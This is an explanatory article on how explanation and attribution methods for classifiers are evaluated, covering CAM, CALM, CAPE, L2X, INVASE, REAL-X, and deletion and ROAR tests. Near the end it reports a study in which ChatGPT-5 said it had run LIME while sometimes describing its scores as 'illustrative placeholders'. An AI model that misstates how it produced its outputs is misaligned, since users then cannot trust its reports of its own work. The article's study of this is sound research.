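The argument also has a gap, because a low threshold ensures only that the kept pixels include a set that preserves the decision by itself. Adding pixels to such a set can change the decision, as it did for Jin and colleagues' photograph of a turtle. When Alkhatib and Lowry kept whole regions of an image in their experiments, the decision held about as often as promised, but it held less reliably when they kept individual pixels.

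Even a random explainer can satisfy the guarantee by keeping almost the entire image, so the size of the kept region is a better measure of attribution quality. Among five explainers tested on six datasets, FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict Shapley values, generally kept the smallest regions, while KernelSHAP kept much larger ones.

Anyone with the classifier can also run it on the kept pixels to see whether the decision holds. For a single image, this gives a definite answer, while the conformal method gives a probability.

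### Running the explainer again

A cruder way to measure certainty is to repeat the explanation and count how often the same features rank highest. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, turn this count into a weight of evidence, the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a particular set of $k$ features is the relevant one. Its prior probability is $1/2^k$, and its probability after the evidence is the share of runs that select exactly this set.

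If 45 of 50 runs select the same two features, the odds rise from 1/3 to 9, a factor of 27 or 4.75 bits. But the prior of 1/4 covers every set that includes the two features, while the count includes only exact matches, so the two probabilities refer to different events. With ten features, an explainer that picked two at random would match in one run out of 45 on average. It would score about −3.9 bits, although random picks are no evidence either way.

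The score is infinite when every run matches the hypothesis or none does. On *Titanic* passenger data, Conti and colleagues tested the hypothesis that sex and ticket class were the two most important features. LIME gave infinite evidence in favour for 27 of 50 passengers and finite positive evidence for the other 23. SHAP's output varied so little that, for each passenger, either every run matched the hypothesis or none did, which produced infinite evidence in favour for 23 passengers and infinite evidence against for 27. Even when 50 out of 50 runs match, the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

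When no outside reference is available, Conti and colleagues use the average of the explainer's own runs as the hypothesis. They prove that the score then goes to infinity as the variation between runs disappears. The proof doesn't require the average to be right, so an explainer that always returned the first two columns of a table would get a perfect score. On every run, a plain gradient map of the three-word review gives no credit to either word of praise.

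An experiment by Conti and colleagues shows how this can happen with LIME. They generated data from three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of them, and trained a classifier on all ten. At some noise levels, LIME's top features matched the three informative ones better than they matched the features the classifier relied on. This difference shrank when they narrowed the range of copies that LIME counted as nearby. They suspect that the default range was too wide for a classifier that curved sharply around these inputs. Running LIME more times at the default range would not have corrected the error.

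## Classifiers that report the location of their evidence

The methods so far explain a classifier that is already trained. One can instead build a classifier that computes a probability for each part of the input as a step toward its decision. For images, this idea began as a fix for class activation mapping, a popular heatmap method.

### Class activation mapping

Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in 2016, and Grad-CAM later extended it to more networks. CAM applies to convolutional networks whose last layer gives each class $y$ a score $f_{yz}$ at each location $z$ of a coarse grid. The network averages each class's scores over the $L$ locations and applies softmax:

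$$p(y\mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_z f_{yz}\Big)$$

The CAM for a class shows the class's score at each location before averaging, scaled to between 0 and 1. One method sets negative scores to zero and divides by the largest score. Another, min-max scaling, subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range.

In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) tried to say in words what one value in such a map means. Their best attempt was roughly "the score at this location before averaging and softmax, relative to the highest score in the image", which they thought even experts would find hard to use. The values don't add up to the class probability, and a location with a value of 0 can still affect the output.

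The map can also change when the classifier's output doesn't. Suppose a network tells huskies from malamutes by their scores at two locations, the dog's head and its body:

| Network | Husky scores (head, body) | Malamute scores (head, body) | Logits | Husky map, divided by largest | Husky map, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 added everywhere | 8, 4 | 4, 4 | 6 and 4 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
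| 8 added at the body | 4, 8 | 0, 8 | 6 and 4 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 |

All three networks give "husky" a probability of 0.88. Kim and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score changes the first kind of map, and that min-max scaling corrects this. But it doesn't help when the added amount varies by location. In the last row, the map highlights the body instead of the head, although the body's scores are the same for both breeds.

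### CALM

Kim and colleagues' replacement, class activation latent mapping (CALM), adds a hidden variable $z$ for the location of the cue that identifies the class. One branch of the network computes $p(z\mid x)$, the probability that the cue is at each location. The other computes $p(y\mid x,z)$, the probability of each class if the cue is there. The class probability is

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

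The map for class $y$ shows the terms of this sum. Each term is the joint probability $p(y,z\mid x)$ that the class is $y$ and the cue is at $z$. The map therefore needs no scaling, and its values add up to the class probability.

For the photograph of the dog, the two branches might give:

| Location | Probability of cue | Husky, if cue is here | Husky and cue here | Malamute and cue here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
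| head | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| body | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| total | 1 | | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Subtracting the malamute map from the husky map leaves 0.56 at the head and 0 at the body, so the head accounts for the whole preference for "husky". If the dog is a husky, the probability that the cue is at the head is $0.63/0.78 = 0.81$. This differs from the 0.9 in the table, which is the probability of a husky if the cue is at the head. (Kim and colleagues' description of $p(y\mid x,z)$ confuses the two.)

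Values also shrink as the grid gets finer. CALM's grid has 784 locations, so the average value in a map is at most 1/784, however strong the evidence. To judge a region such as the head, a reader has to add up the values inside it.

The training photographs have class labels but no marked cues. One version of CALM simply maximises the probability of the correct class. Another uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for models with hidden variables. It first estimates where the cue is, given the correct label, which here gives 0.81 for the head and 0.19 for the body. It then uses these estimates as weights and adjusts the network to minimise

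$$-\sum_z p(z\mid x,y)\,\log p(y,z\mid x)$$

### The bird-part test

To test whether the maps find the right cues, Kim and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species with detailed annotations. A fish crow and a Brandt's cormorant, for example, differ in the annotations only at the head and wings, so a map of their differences should highlight those parts. For 191 pairs of species, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and measured how well the result picked out the pixels of the differing parts.

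| Method | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| CALM, expectation-maximization | 34.3 |
| CAM | 29.6 |
| CALM, direct training | 27.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 16.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 15.7 |
| Plain gradient | 13.9 |

The test assumes that a network relies on the parts where the annotations differ, but it might rely on the background or an unannotated detail. CALM is also a different network from the one the other methods explain, so part of its lead could come from using different cues.

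The gap between the two versions of CALM is puzzling. The experiments recomputed the weights at every training step, and in that case both versions have the same gradient:

$$\sum_z p(z\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(y,z\mid x) = \sum_z \frac{\nabla p(y,z\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} = \nabla\log p(y\mid x)$$

The 7-point difference, which is larger than CALM's lead over CAM, must therefore come from something other than the two objectives, such as numerical details of the implementation.

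The expectation-maximization version classified 70.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was also 2 points lower on a dataset of everyday objects, but about 1 point higher on the bird dataset.

### One location per decision

CALM assumes that each decision rests on a cue at one location, but a decision often needs cues from several. Suppose a classifier has to choose between a husky, a malamute and a wolf. The ears rule out only the malamute, and the eyes rule out only the wolf. Each location gives a score of 5 to the animals it allows and 0 to the one it rules out, so either location alone gives "husky" a probability of about 0.5. An ordinary network averages the scores before applying softmax, which gives 5 for the husky and 2.5 for each of the others, and a probability of 0.86 for the husky. CALM averages the probabilities instead,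 so it can't get above 0.5 with the same local evidence.

A deep network can get around this because its features at one location draw on much of the image. The features at the ears can include information about the eyes. CALM can then reach a high probability with the cue "at the ears", but the map no longer shows where the evidence was.

The class probabilities also don't determine the map. If every location has information about the whole dog, a second network could swap what the first computes at the head and at the body. It would give every photograph the same class probabilities, but the two values in each map would be swapped. Kim and colleagues argue that CALM satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical outputs have identical maps. Their claim holds only if the cue's location counts as part of the output.

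*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook co-written by one of CALM's creators, notes that inputs and labels alone are not guaranteed to be enough for learning which cues a model should use. Marking the right cues in some training images would help, but a network could still move information between locations.

### CAPE

*CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar map from an ordinary classifier's last layer, adding only one trainable number. Like CALM, it multiplies the probability of each class at a location by the probability of that location. It computes the first by applying softmax over the classes at each location, and the second by averaging the scores of all classes at each location and applying softmax over the locations.

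Without further training, CAPE's output depends on the same arbitrary shifts as CAM. With the original network's scores in the first table, CAPE gives "husky" a probability of 0.92. Adding 8 to the scores at the body moves nearly all the weight there and lowers the probability to 0.50. The ordinary classifier gives 0.88 in both cases.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train the CAPE layer to imitate the ordinary classifier. After this training, CAPE's accuracy on ImageNet was 74.4% to 74.6%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary classifier, but the two chose the same class for only about 88% of images. They conclude that CAPE's maps explain CAPE's decisions and should not be used to explain those of the ordinary classifier.

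CAPE's class probabilities can be far too low. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch, CAPE assigned an average probability of 6.8% on ImageNet to the class it predicted, although about 75% of its predictions were correct. The values in its map for an image add up to the class probability, but neither that total nor the individual values match how often the network is right.

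Because the values add up, they can be totalled by region over many images, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for a network that detects a form of leukaemia in images of single white blood cells. Between 55% and 65% of the total came from outside the cell, depending on how they trained the network. The network may be using the neighbouring red blood cells, a possibility they suggest studying further. But the area outside the cell is also the largest region, and its features can include information from the cell itself.

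This problem is worse in transformers, where every patch can use information from every other patch. On the bird photographs, a transformer lost almost no accuracy with CAPE, but CAPE's maps spread over the whole image, as did those of the other methods.

### Models that choose what to show

Another design hides part of the input from the network that makes the decision. Tao Lei and colleagues proposed this for text in 2016. A selector network reads the whole text and picks some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists three usual requirements for a rationale: it should be enough to classify the text, leave no relevant information in the other words, and consist of a few continuous passages.

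L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), and INVASE, from the same year, apply the idea to any kind of input. L2X shows at most a fixed number of components, which the user chooses in advance. INVASE lets the number vary. For each component $i$, its selector computes a selection probability $q_i$ and then shows or hides the component at random with that probability. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

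$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid \text{shown components}) - \lambda\cdot(\text{number shown})\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of showing a component.

A selection probability of 0.8 means that the selector shows the component in 80% of random draws, not that the component has an 80% chance of supporting the decision. With the other selection probabilities fixed, the objective for a given input is a weighted average of its values with component $i$ shown (weight $q_i$) and hidden (weight $1-q_i$). The maximum is therefore at $q_i = 0$ or $q_i = 1$, unless the two values are equal. The randomness helps with training, but ideal training would remove it.

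The selection also depends on the price. Suppose the predictor gives the true probability of a positive decision for the components it sees. For the three-word review, this is 1 if it sees "excellent" and the absence of "refund", 3/4 if it sees only the absence of "refund", and 3/8 if it sees nothing. With these numbers, the best choice is:

| Price $\lambda$ | Components shown |
|---|---|
| below 0.29 | absence of "refund" and one word of praise |
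| 0.29 to 0.69 | absence of "refund" |
| above 0.69 | none |

If the selector uses "excellent" as its word of praise, the probability of selecting that word drops from 1 to 0 when the selection penalty rises above 0.29, even though the review and the classifier stay the same.

### How a selector can leak the answer

The table assumes that the predictor uses only the values it receives. When the selector and predictor train together, they can do better by using a code. The selector reads the whole review, so it can work out the decision itself. It can then pass on the first component, which records whether "excellent" is present, for every positive review and nothing for every negative one. The predictor learns to output "positive" whenever it receives a component, whatever its value. It is then always right and never receives more than one component.

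For a review that contains only "superb", this selector would give the absence of "excellent" as the reason for a positive decision, even though only a quarter of the reviews without "excellent" are positive.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that such codes are the best solution under INVASE's objective when the input determines the class and has at least as many components as there are classes. These codes need to select at most one component per input. The researchers also found a code in practice, when L2X classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly despite being allowed only one pixel of each.

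A selector can also omit a component that determines which others matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If it is, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death; if not, a chest X-ray may be the best guide. The selector can pass only the relevant image to the predictor, which can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The explanation then leaves out the blood test, even though the test matters for every patient.

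Leaks can occur without a trained selector. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that explanations made for one class, such as those from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, can make that class look more likely than it is. In the paper's example, a discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, and it includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation that highlights only evidence for a return can leave out "denies", which makes the chance appear to be 80%.

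### Training the predictor separately

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes a fix called REAL-X, which trains the predictor on inputs with each component hidden at random with probability 1/2. The selector doesn't influence this training, so the predictor can't learn a code. Given only that "excellent" is absent, the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 1/4.

When the labels are a classifier's own decisions, the probability that an ideal predictor of this kind assigns to the original decision is the same-decision probability for the components shown. REAL-X is then a fast way to search for small sets of components with a high same-decision probability. Training takes a while, but afterwards each explanation needs only one run of the selector.

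To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues also trained an independent predictor on randomly hidden components and gave it each method's selections. On handwritten digits, the accuracies were:

| Method | With its own predictor | With the independent predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When the predictor hasn't been trained on the code in L2X's selections, its accuracy is little better than guessing among ten digits. The comparison gives REAL-X an advantage because its own predictor is trained in the same way as the independent one. But two radiologists who ranked the selections on 50 chest X-rays, without this predictor, also put REAL-X first almost every time.

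On artificial data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X and INVASE selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs. But up to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with about 3% for INVASE.

### Leaks that remain

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem more generally. An explanation encodes if the choice of components gives information about the class beyond what the displayed values give. Their example has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label matches $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, in both cases with probability 0.9. A selector that may show only one bit shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$.

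A reader who sees $a = 1$ and ignores how the selector chose it should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because half the time the label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader who knows the selector's rule can infer that $c = 1$ and should raise that probability to 0.9. The explanation encodes because these two probabilities differ.

REAL-X doesn't prevent this. Its predictor can't use the code and gives 0.7, which is still higher than the 0.5 it would give from $c$ alone. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one component, its selections matched this kind of encoding on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation like this one, and on every image in a test with cats and dogs. Their remedy, STRIPE-X, scores explanations and penalizes any information that the choice itself carries.

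Explanations written by a language model, Llama 3, showed the same pattern. The model read reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", some followed by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. It was then prompted to list every word it had used to judge the film. In over 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right.

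*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) avoids leaks by choosing components one at a time, using only the values already shown. For the reviews, the method might check for "refund", then for "excellent", and for "superb" only if "excellent" is absent. The order can't reveal anything new, because anyone who sees the same values could predict the next choice. But the method shows three components for a review with only "superb", although two of them would guarantee the decision.

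Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to training both networks together, because a separate predictor has to cope with every possible subset of components. L2X and INVASE replace a hidden component with a fixed value such as zero, which makes it easy to recognise. *Hide&Seek* replaces it with a random value $\hat x_i$ from the data. It also replaces a proportion of each component instead of hiding it completely:

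$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\hat x_i$$

The mask $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty on large masks increases during training, so the networks first learn to predict and then learn to predict from less of the input. Ellinson and colleagues report that this method outperforms earlier selectors and trains quickly, and they found no leakage in their experiments.

A mask value is not a probability, and a small one may hide little of the input. Suppose "excellent" is coded as 1 or 0 and has a mask of 0.1. If the word is present, $z_i$ is 0.1 or 1, depending on the random replacement $\hat x_i$. If it is absent, $z_i$ is 0 or 0.9. These four values are all different, so the predictor can use $z_i$ to determine whether the word is present, even though the small mask makes the word seem unimportant. Continuous inputs can't be recovered exactly in this way, because many combinations of $x_i$ and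 $\hat x_i$ give the same $z_i$.

### Whether the probability describes the decision

A selector can also explain an existing classifier if its predictor learns from that classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) both describe L2X as training a new model to imitate the original one. The new model may reach the same decisions from different words, and the selected words then explain the new model rather than the original. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* avoids a second classifier by searching for a mask on a trained classifier's input.

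CALM's probabilities describe a step in its own calculation. Changing the probability of a cue at the head from 0.7 to 0.5 would lower the probability of "husky" from 0.78 to 0.70. But the network averages over all locations instead of picking one, so "the cue was at the head" is not an event that anyone can observe. A modified last step could draw a location at random and then a class, and "head" and "husky" would occur together in 63% of runs. That frequency would confirm the architecture's arithmetic, but it wouldn't show whether the network would still predict "husky" if the body were hidden, because the features at the head may depend on the body.

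## Testing attributions and probabilities of support

Researchers don't know which inputs a large network relied on, so they test attributions indirectly. Randomising the network's weights can show that a map hardly depends on the network, but a map of random speckles also does well on this test. Most other tests either remove the highest-scoring inputs and track the output, or use a task where researchers know in advance which inputs matter.

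### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that are now standard. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

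Both tests use only the order of the scores. Suppose that, in the three-word review, we remove the absence of "refund" by adding the word. Any map that ranks this absence first then gets the best possible result on both tests. The plain gradient ranks it first but gives no credit to either word of praise.

The replacement values matter as much as the ranking. If removing a component instead means giving it its value in the empty review, the absence of "refund" has no effect, and the two rankings below change places:

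| Ranking | Area under deletion curve, "refund" added | Area, empty review as blank |
|---|---|---|
| absence of "refund" first (plain gradient, LIME, Shapley values) | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| words of praise first (Integrated Gradients from the empty review) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A deletion test therefore tends to favour methods that use the same replacement values as the test.

Replacing pixels can also create evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the network may classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because the contents of a small blurred patch can often be inferred from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins close to the real image, while insertion from a black image begins far from it. It also finds that spread-out maps do better on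 insertion and sharp ones on deletion, so which method ranks first can depend on the test.

Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method, also called RISE, blacks out random parts of an image and gives each pixel the average class score over the copies in which it stays visible. If each component of the review is kept half the time, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, which equal the same-decision probabilities with each component fixed in turn. For a photograph, the reference distribution would consist of partly blacked-out images.

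### Removing and retraining

A network may fail on an altered image because the image is unlike those it was trained on, not because the image lacks information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

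ROAR (remove and retrain) tests an attribution method by using it to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replacing the top fraction, and training a new network on the result. The better the ranking, the less the new network should be able to learn. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking on three datasets. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which use the average square or the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better than random.

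ROAR can give a correct attribution a poor score. Suppose that "excellent" and "superb" always occur together and a classifier uses only "excellent". A correct attribution ranks "excellent" highest, so ROAR removes it, but the retrained classifier can use "superb" instead and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once all the redundant inputs are gone. Even then, ROAR measures how much information remains in the data rather than which inputs the original network used.

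A map can also get a better ROAR result without containing more information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed attribution maps without using the network or the image, so the smoothing could not add any such information. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. Smoothing also improved results under ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults.

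For example, suppose the label equals the first of two independent random bits, and an attribution of (2, 1) or (1, 2) shows which bit a model relies on. Replacing both scores with their sum, and then subtracting a small amount from the second, gives the same map for every model. The map then contains no information about the model, but the first bit always has the higher score, so it is removed and retrained accuracy falls to chance.

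In photographs, the main cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a set of bird pictures, a retrained classifier was 71% accurate after Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels, but 28% accurate after they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels. The shape of the removed area may partly explain why the two SmoothGrad variants did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these seemed to remove whole objects.

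### Tasks with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst possible ranking of the features. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they removed the informative features. Because the informative features are known in advance, data like these can be used to check the tests as well as the attributions. Annotated photographs, such as those in the bird-part benchmark, are a weaker substitute, because a network may use something that nobody annotated.

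Attributions can be checked completely on data that follow logical rules. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one input is true) and added inputs that had no effect on the answer. They trained 33,600 networks, including retrained ones, and focused on those whose original network answered every test case correctly. An input needed for the answer should score above every irrelevant one. All 12 attribution methods sometimes violated this requirement, but it is strict, since a little noise in the score of one irrelevant input is enough to violate it.

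Schwenke and Atzmueller then hid the low-scoring inputs and retrained. The new networks were often more accurate than could be logically justified from the visible relevant inputs. Sometimes a network gave different answers for identical relevant inputs, so it must have used the pattern of visible and hidden irrelevant ones. A selector trained together with a predictor can leak the answer similarly, but here ordinary attribution methods leaked it without such training, and the researchers could not determine why.

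Even for a logical rule, the correct attribution depends on how relevance is defined. In "true OR true", changing either input alone leaves the result true. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues counted neither input as relevant. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) counts both as relevant and uses each input's degree of responsibility, here 1/2, as the correct attribution.

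They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables, trained a network to compute each one perfectly, and compared the attributions with the exact responsibilities. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. The averages for formulas with ten variables were:

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR as well |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
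| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Gradient times input | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX is the paper's own method and was built to approximate responsibility, so its lead is unsurprising. The Shapley results are harder to interpret as errors, because even a program that computed Shapley values exactly would lose points. For the three-word review, the responsibilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, while the exact Shapley values are 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24. With ten variables there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so one could compute the exact value of the quantity each method is meant to estimate and grade the method against that.

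### Preferences for certain words and positions

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated 20-token texts from a few words or punctuation marks, assigned the labels at random, and trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each. Because the tokens are unrelated to the labels, the top-scoring token should be equally likely to appear in any position over many texts.

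In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the plain gradient differed most from the other five methods in the positions it chose, and in one case it strongly favoured the start of the text. ModernBERT's attributions usually depended less on position than BERT's, but more on the token's identity. Two common faithfulness scores, which measure how the class probability changes when only the top token is removed or only the top token is kept, were close to 0 for every method, so they did not detect the problem.

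Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias at least partly to the methods, because different methods disagreed about the same network. That is reasonable, although methods can also disagree because they measure different things. The test also counts only each text's top-scoring token, however small its score. A slight bias in a network that barely responds to its input could therefore look like a strong one.

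The second task used real sentences. Each text combined three sentences that all described causes, or three that did not, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. If one sentence dominates, it should therefore come first, second and last equally often. BERT's attributions leaned towards the last sentence. Since BERT itself may give more weight to late sentences, this result separates the effect of the method from that of the model less well than a comparison between methods does.

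### Holding the amount of text equal

One existing test for language models keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, blanks the rest, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. A second version removes words with these probabilities. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods with higher average scores kept more text, which gave them an advantage. On film reviews, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80 across methods. Random scores kept the most words and, in the version that keeps words, beat all but one of the real methods.

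Huang and Chan correct this by choosing a power for each method and raising all its scores to that power, so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve, where higher is better.

Huang and Chan also propose Grad-ELLM, which combines the gradient of the next token's logit with a measure of how strongly the model's attention connects each word to that token. On the removal version, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both main models, with 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. Its lead on the first model comes entirely from one of five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM falls slightly behind DeepLIFT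 and further behind two other methods. They also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on the same measures, which gives it an advantage.

On the version that keeps words, no method was best overall. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. The model may need most of a text to interpret it, or the methods may rank the top words in the wrong order.

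According to Huang and Chan, methods that do well on this test produce "well-calibrated probabilities of importance". The scores are used as probabilities of keeping a word, but calibration requires an event whose occurrences can be counted, and "this word is important" is not such an event. The correction can also change a score from 0.5 to 0.25 without any change in the evidence.

### Asking the model which inputs it used

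A language model can also report its own attributions. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude-4.6-Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B whether pairs of database records described the same thing, such as the same camera. The models also had to score how much each field or word influenced their answer, and to suggest a changed record that would reverse it.

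For scores given to whole fields, the area under the removal curve (lower is better) was 0.15 to 0.32, compared with less than 0.1 for methods that repeatedly ran the model on altered records. The models' suggested changes reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for those methods. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a method that keeps trying changes until the answer flips has already tested its suggestion.

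The two kinds of self-report also disagreed. At the level of single words, at most 5% of the words a model changed were among those it had scored highest. That overlap is very low, even though some disagreement is legitimate because an input can matter without being part of the smallest change that reverses a decision.

Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME, but sometimes described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the algorithm. Llama gave a different procedure from one record to the next. The self-reports were still a useful starting point, because a search concentrated on the fields or words the models had named was almost as reliable as a full search and used a tenth to a hundredth of the tokens.

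One of the methods in the comparison, CERTA, reports probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. It copies values from other records and counts how often the classifier's decision flips. Its "necessity" is the share of flips in which a given field was one of those changed. This is closer to Watson and colleagues' recall than to Pearl's probability of necessity, so users need to know what was counted even when a method reports probabilities.

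### Checking a stated 80%

Suppose a program reports that the absence of "refund" supports a positive decision with 80% probability. If this is a same-decision probability, anyone can test it by drawing 1,200 new reviews without "refund" from the reference distribution and running the classifier on each. If the 80% figure is correct, about 960 decisions should be positive, with a standard deviation of about 14. The true probability is 3/4, so the count will be near 900, which shows that the figure is wrong.

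If the 80% is a probability of necessity, we can test it by adding "refund" to positive reviews that lack the word and counting how many become negative. All of them do, so the claim is also wrong under this reading, but here the figure is too low.

To test a method rather than one claim, one can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the event, the components that stay fixed and the reference distribution before seeing any results.
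2. Run the method on several hundred inputs that played no part in developing it, and record each explanation with its stated probability.
3. For each explanation, draw a fresh input that agrees with the original on the fixed components. Inputs from the method's own search don't count, because they favour the set it chose.
4. Run the classifier and record whether the decision holds.
5. Group the explanations by stated probability and compare each group's count with the expected one.

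Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for 200 explanations in each group:

| Stated probability | Expected count | Range expected 95% of the time | Decisions that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 106 to 134 | 118 |
| 80% | 160 | 149 to 171 | 142 |
| 95% | 190 | 184 to 196 | 176 |

The result for the 60% group is consistent with its label. In the other two groups, the decision held in only 71% and 88% of cases, so this method is overconfident when it assigns a high probability of support.

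Group counts can hide errors that cancel out. If half of the explanations in the 80% group had a true probability of 100% and the other half 60%, about 160 decisions would hold, as expected, even though every claim would be wrong. Drawing 100 inputs for each explanation would reveal these errors. If an explanation's true probability were 80%, between 72 and 88 decisions would match about 95% of the time, but these explanations would give either 100 or about 60 matches.

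A method can also pass without being informative. For example, one that fixes no components and reports 3/8 for every positive review is perfectly calibrated. The results should therefore include the number of fixed components and the probability with none fixed. Repeating the count with real inputs, where enough of them match, is also useful, because probabilities that are accurate for the method's own artificial copies can be wrong for the inputs the classifier receives in use.

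A posterior probability needs a different check, because the true contribution doesn't vary from draw to draw. If a sampling method estimates the Shapley value of "excellent" 1,000 times, about 950 of its 95% intervals should contain the exact value, 1/12. Testing a claim that a contribution is positive with 80% probability requires many components with known values. About 80% of the components assigned that probability should have positive contributions. The result depends on how many components have no effect, so the test set should resemble the intended use. Small Boolean formulas provide exact values. For large networks, researchers have to compare against a longer run of the same method instead, as Slack and colleagues did for BayesLIME, and this can't reveal an error that both runs share.

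If the cue's location is a hidden variable inside the network, researchers can't test a claim that the cue was at the dog's head with 80% probability by counting how often such claims are correct, because they can't observe the location. They can plant a cue, for instance by pasting a small symbol that determines the label into each training image, and check whether the map highlights it. This tests whether the map can locate a cue in the image, but the hidden variable remains unobservable.
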